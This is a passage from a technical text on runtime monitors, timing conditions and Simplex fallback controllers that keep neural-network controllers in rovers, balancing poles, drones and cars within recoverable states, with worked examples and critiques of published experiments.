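A motionless pole that leans by 6 degrees has a value of 0.36, so it is easy to save. If a pole at the same angle is falling at 40 degrees per second, the value is 1 and the pole is at the limit. A monitor that checked only the angle would treat both cases alike.

Engineers rarely know the exact recoverable set, so they use a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable. If this set is much too small, the fallback takes over when it doesn't need to. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating separate sets for different path curvatures. Their robot must stay within 1 m of its path. Before the robot runs, a program divides its possible states into small cells and tries to prove for each cell that the fallback will bring the robot back without exceeding that distance. During operation, the decision module uses only the sets for the curvatures just ahead.

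The module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which was less than 10% of the control period.

Other designs compute more at run time. Some calculate all the states the system could reach in the near future, and others adjust an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Jäger and colleagues warn that such calculations may not finish within the control period. A system that uses them should therefore switch to the fallback unless the check has finished and approved the command.

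### The timing condition

The fallback can save the system only if its first command takes effect while the system is still in the recoverable set. Until then, the learned controller's last command stays in force. The condition is

*t*_detect + *t*_switch + *C* < *t*_leave

where *t*_detect is the longest time the monitor may need to detect the danger, *t*_switch is the longest time needed to switch controllers and *C* is the fallback's WCET. The right-hand side is the shortest time in which the system could leave the recoverable set. If other tasks can interrupt the fallback, engineers have to use its worst response time for *C*.

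Suppose a rover drives towards a wall at 3 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs 1.5 m to stop. Its lidar delivers a new scan every 100 ms. Processing the scan takes at most 30 ms, switching to the fallback takes 10 ms and the fallback needs 20 ms. The rover can cross the monitor's alarm distance just after a scan, so up to 160 ms may pass before it brakes. It travels 0.48 m in that time, so the alarm distance must be more than 1.98 m.

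With an alarm distance of 2.1 m, the rover can travel another 0.6 m before it leaves the recoverable set. It covers that distance in 200 ms, so the condition holds. With an alarm distance of 1.8 m, it has only 100 ms, so the condition fails. In the worst case, the rover starts to brake 1.32 m from the wall and hits it at about 1 m/s.

An obstacle can also appear closer than the alarm distance. The rover can stop for a box that lands 1 m ahead only if it is driving no faster than about 2 m/s. A faster monitor would help only a little, so engineers have to limit the speed where obstacles can appear suddenly.

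The calculation also has to allow for the worst command the learned controller could give. At a steady 1 m/s, the rover needs about 0.33 m to react and stop. If the learned controller accelerates the rover at 3 m/s² during the 160 ms delay, that distance rises to 0.56 m.

### What different monitors can miss

The simplest monitor is a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm if a result is late. It cannot detect a wrong result that arrives on time. It can also miss a frozen camera, because the network may keep processing the same old image on schedule. If engineers set the timer to the time within which 99% of runs finish, a network that runs ten times a second will trigger it about once every ten seconds. The fallback would take over each time, often because a result was only a millisecond late.

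An input monitor compares new data with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It may flag a horse in the road before the network labels it a vehicle. But it can miss mistakes on scenes that resemble the training data, including mistakes caused by an attacker's tiny changes to the image. It can also raise an alarm when the network performs well on unfamiliar data, as the pole-balancing controller tested by Lin and colleagues did. A car with an oversensitive monitor might slow down every time it rained.

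Output monitors check for results that are implausible or contradict each other. If a pedestrian seems to move 5 m in a tenth of a second, at least one of the two positions is wrong. If the lidar detects an object that the camera network does not, one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Comparing sensors doesn't help if both miss the same thing, as all five classifiers did for 36 of the 600 hazard recordings. If the car brakes at every disagreement, an error by the less reliable sensor can stop it.

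A monitor of the physical state checks quantities such as speed, tilt and distance to obstacles. It can catch faults that nobody expected, because its checks don't depend on why the learned controller is misbehaving. However, it detects only the effects of those faults on the machine, which may leave little time to react, and it can't account for an obstacle that its sensors miss. False alarms are most frequent in tight spaces, because normal driving there already comes close to the limits.

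Engineers can combine these monitors, or derive an alarm from conformal prediction as Lin and colleagues did, but the false alarms add up. Suppose a vehicle has four monitors that each make ten checks a second and raise a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. If any alarm triggers the fallback, the fallback will take over needlessly about every four minutes.

### Two machines with a neural network and a fallback

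Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems for a balancing pole and a rover. Each system ran on a single chip under a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network on ordinary Linux. The other ran the monitor and the fallback, and only it could control the motors. The two virtual machines had separate processor cores and memory. A crash or break-in on the neural network's side should therefore cause nothing worse than a bad or missing command.

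A small network with 769 parameters kept the pole upright on a motor-driven arm. The monitor ran every 2 ms and used a formula like the one above, with four quantities instead of two. The fallback took over when the formula's value reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. The monitor also checked whether the network had delivered a fresh command. When the researchers pushed the pole, the network made it less stable. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole before the network resumed.

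In 10,000 measurements, evaluating the formula never took more than 0.4 microseconds. Getting a command from the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, and the control period was 4 ms. With so little margin, further testing might well produce a late command, so the check for fresh commands is essential.

This monitor tested the current state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction, since one bad command could push the pole out of the recoverable set. They left out the prediction because time was short and their estimate of the set was cautious, and they never saw this failure in their tests.

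The rover drove along a 20 m corridor. Its monitor defined three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s for an obstacle in the outer zone and to 1 m/s for one in the middle zone. For an obstacle in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until an operator acknowledged the stop. The researchers tested this system in three ways.

| Fault or hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant command to drive at almost 3 m/s towards a wall | The rover slowed in stages and stopped in time |
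| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | The monitor limited the speed in several places, and the rover finished the course |

These tests show that the mechanism works, but they cover only individual runs and do not establish a collision rate. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, so a different floor might need different zones. The rover's monitor and fallback also ran on a reduced version of Linux. All 3,000 timing measurements were within the 100 ms deadline, but they do not establish an upper bound.

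The side zones are a weak point. The researchers made them small because larger zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about 2 m wide. They considered this safe because the network normally cannot command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit, so their argument does not cover the attack, even though the rover completed the run.

### Tolerating some missed deadlines

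Many controllers can tolerate a few missed deadlines if engineers limit how the misses cluster, so a system doesn't have to switch to its fallback every time a result is late. Engineers might require at least four of any five consecutive runs to finish on time, or allow no more than two misses in a row. They also have to choose what happens after a miss. The machine can repeat its last command or use a command of zero, and the computer can either stop the late run or let it finish and skip the next one.

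Xu and colleagues argue that a miss matters more in a critical manoeuvre than in steady motion. Suppose a car at 20 m/s misses one steering update and travels 2 m before the next. If its direction is wrong by 0.001 radians in steady motion, it drifts 2 mm. During a swerve, its direction might be wrong by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and the same miss would put it 20 cm off course.

Control engineers traditionally check whether a system is stable, that is, whether it eventually returns to its intended state. A stable car can still leave its lane before it recovers. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate the largest distance between the path the system follows when it misses deadlines and the ideal path, where it misses none. The system is safe if this distance stays below a limit, which depends on the surroundings. A deviation of 20 cm may be harmless on a wide road but not beside a parked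 lorry.

Each run can meet or miss its deadline, so 100 runs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to check one by one. One of their methods checks every permitted pattern over a short stretch, for example 16 runs, which have at most 65,536. It encloses all the resulting states in simple shapes and repeats the calculation from those shapes. It keeps a separate shape for each number of consecutive misses to track how many more are allowed. The shapes include states that the system could never reach, so the result is an upper bound on the deviation and may be too high.

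They tried this on a model of a small racing car with a control period of 20 ms and a deviation limit of 0.01. When a run was late, the computer stopped it and used a command of zero. If the computer never missed two deadlines in a row, the deviation was at most 0.0070, so the car was safe. Allowing two misses in a row raised the bound to 0.0169, which is above the limit. The car was stable in both cases, so a stability check would not have revealed the difference.

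The second result doesn't prove that two misses are dangerous, because the bound may be too high. The first result holds only for a simplified model of a car driving almost straight, so it provides little evidence about sharp manoeuvres, where misses matter most.

Engineers also need a reason to believe that two misses in a row will not happen. A method like the one by Quinton and colleagues can limit how often results are late, or a watchdog can count the misses and start the fallback early enough to prevent a second one.

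Designers can plan for missed deadlines. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues simulated five car controllers sharing a processor that could run only two of them in each 20 ms period. They tested random patterns of misses to estimate how many each controller could tolerate, and used the estimates to build a repeating schedule. They then calculated each controller's exact deviations under that schedule, and all five stayed within their limits. This calculation didn't depend on the random tests, but it covered only one starting state per controller.

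A similar calculation can cover wrong results if engineers can limit the size of the error. For example, if every estimate of speed or position is within 20% of the true value, they can calculate how far apart the system's possible states might get. This works for a network whose distance estimates are slightly off, but not for one that misses a pedestrian.

Sometimes a controller can have a rough answer now or a better one later. Xu and colleagues simulated a car with a small network on board and a larger one on a remote computer. The small network took 20 ms and had an error of 43%, while the larger one took 200 ms, including transmission, and had an error of 21%. The average tracking error was 114 with the small network alone, 41 with the larger one alone and 27 when the controller used both. If the connection failed, the car would have only the small network.

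### Monitors that depend on learned components

A state monitor for a car needs the positions of obstacles. If these come from the same camera network that the driving software uses, a pedestrian missed by the network will also be missing from the monitor's calculation. The car may then seem to be well inside the recoverable set just before it hits someone. A second network would help only when it does not make the same mistake. A learned monitor therefore has functional uncertainty of its own.

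*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that detects obstacles from the geometry of lidar measurements, without learning. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 m, the monitor will detect an obstacle 0.4 m high from 15 m away. If the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s², its speed limit is then 12 m/s (43 km/h), the highest speed from which it can stop within 15 m.

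The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

An earlier version of this monitor makes the car stop for any critical obstacle in its field of view, even one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary stops by letting the monitor use the lane positions found by the learned driving software. They prove that if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other, this change preserves the original guarantee, which covers only failures of the learned obstacle detector. The monitor must not use anything that the learned obstacle detector relies on, because one fault could then cause errors in both.

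They also write that using lane positions introduces no new failure modes. That seems too strong, because by their own formulas the new monitor leaves a higher risk than the original when both learned functions fail. Suppose a lane error makes the car's plan unsafe 10% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the new monitor half the time. If both errors occur, the plan is unsafe 91% of the time without a monitor, 10% with the original monitor and about 51% with the new one. In their test system, a single network produces both the lanes and the obstacles, so fog or glare could easily cause both errors at once.

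Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor request a new plan from the driving software before overriding the old one. This can avoid a sudden stop, but engineers have to include the time for the second attempt in the timing condition.

### When stopping is not safe

A rover in a corridor can usually stop without harm, but a balancing pole or a drone falls if its motors stop. Fallbacks for the pole and the drone therefore have to keep controlling the machine, which makes them harder to verify than a routine that only applies the brakes.

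A drone's fallback also needs enough energy to land. If the drone is 60 m up, descends at 2 m/s and uses at most 200 W, landing takes 30 seconds and at most 6 kJ. If the battery holds less than that, the drone is outside the recoverable set, regardless of its horizontal position or how well it is flying. Its monitor therefore has to check the battery against a worst-case energy bound, including before the drone climbs.

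According to Rueß, current safety practice usually relies on a human operator as the last fallback, as with aircraft autopilots. The operator's reaction time is then part of the timing condition. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time. The operator in Tempe was watching a television show and had no warning, so the condition could not be met.

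Even a car cannot always stop safely, for example on a level crossing or on a motorway with a lorry close behind, so false alarms can cause accidents. If a monitor causes one needless emergency stop every 100 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, it will cause a collision every 100,000 hours on average. Engineers have to compare that rate with the rate at which the monitor prevents collisions, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the learned component makes a dangerous mistake.
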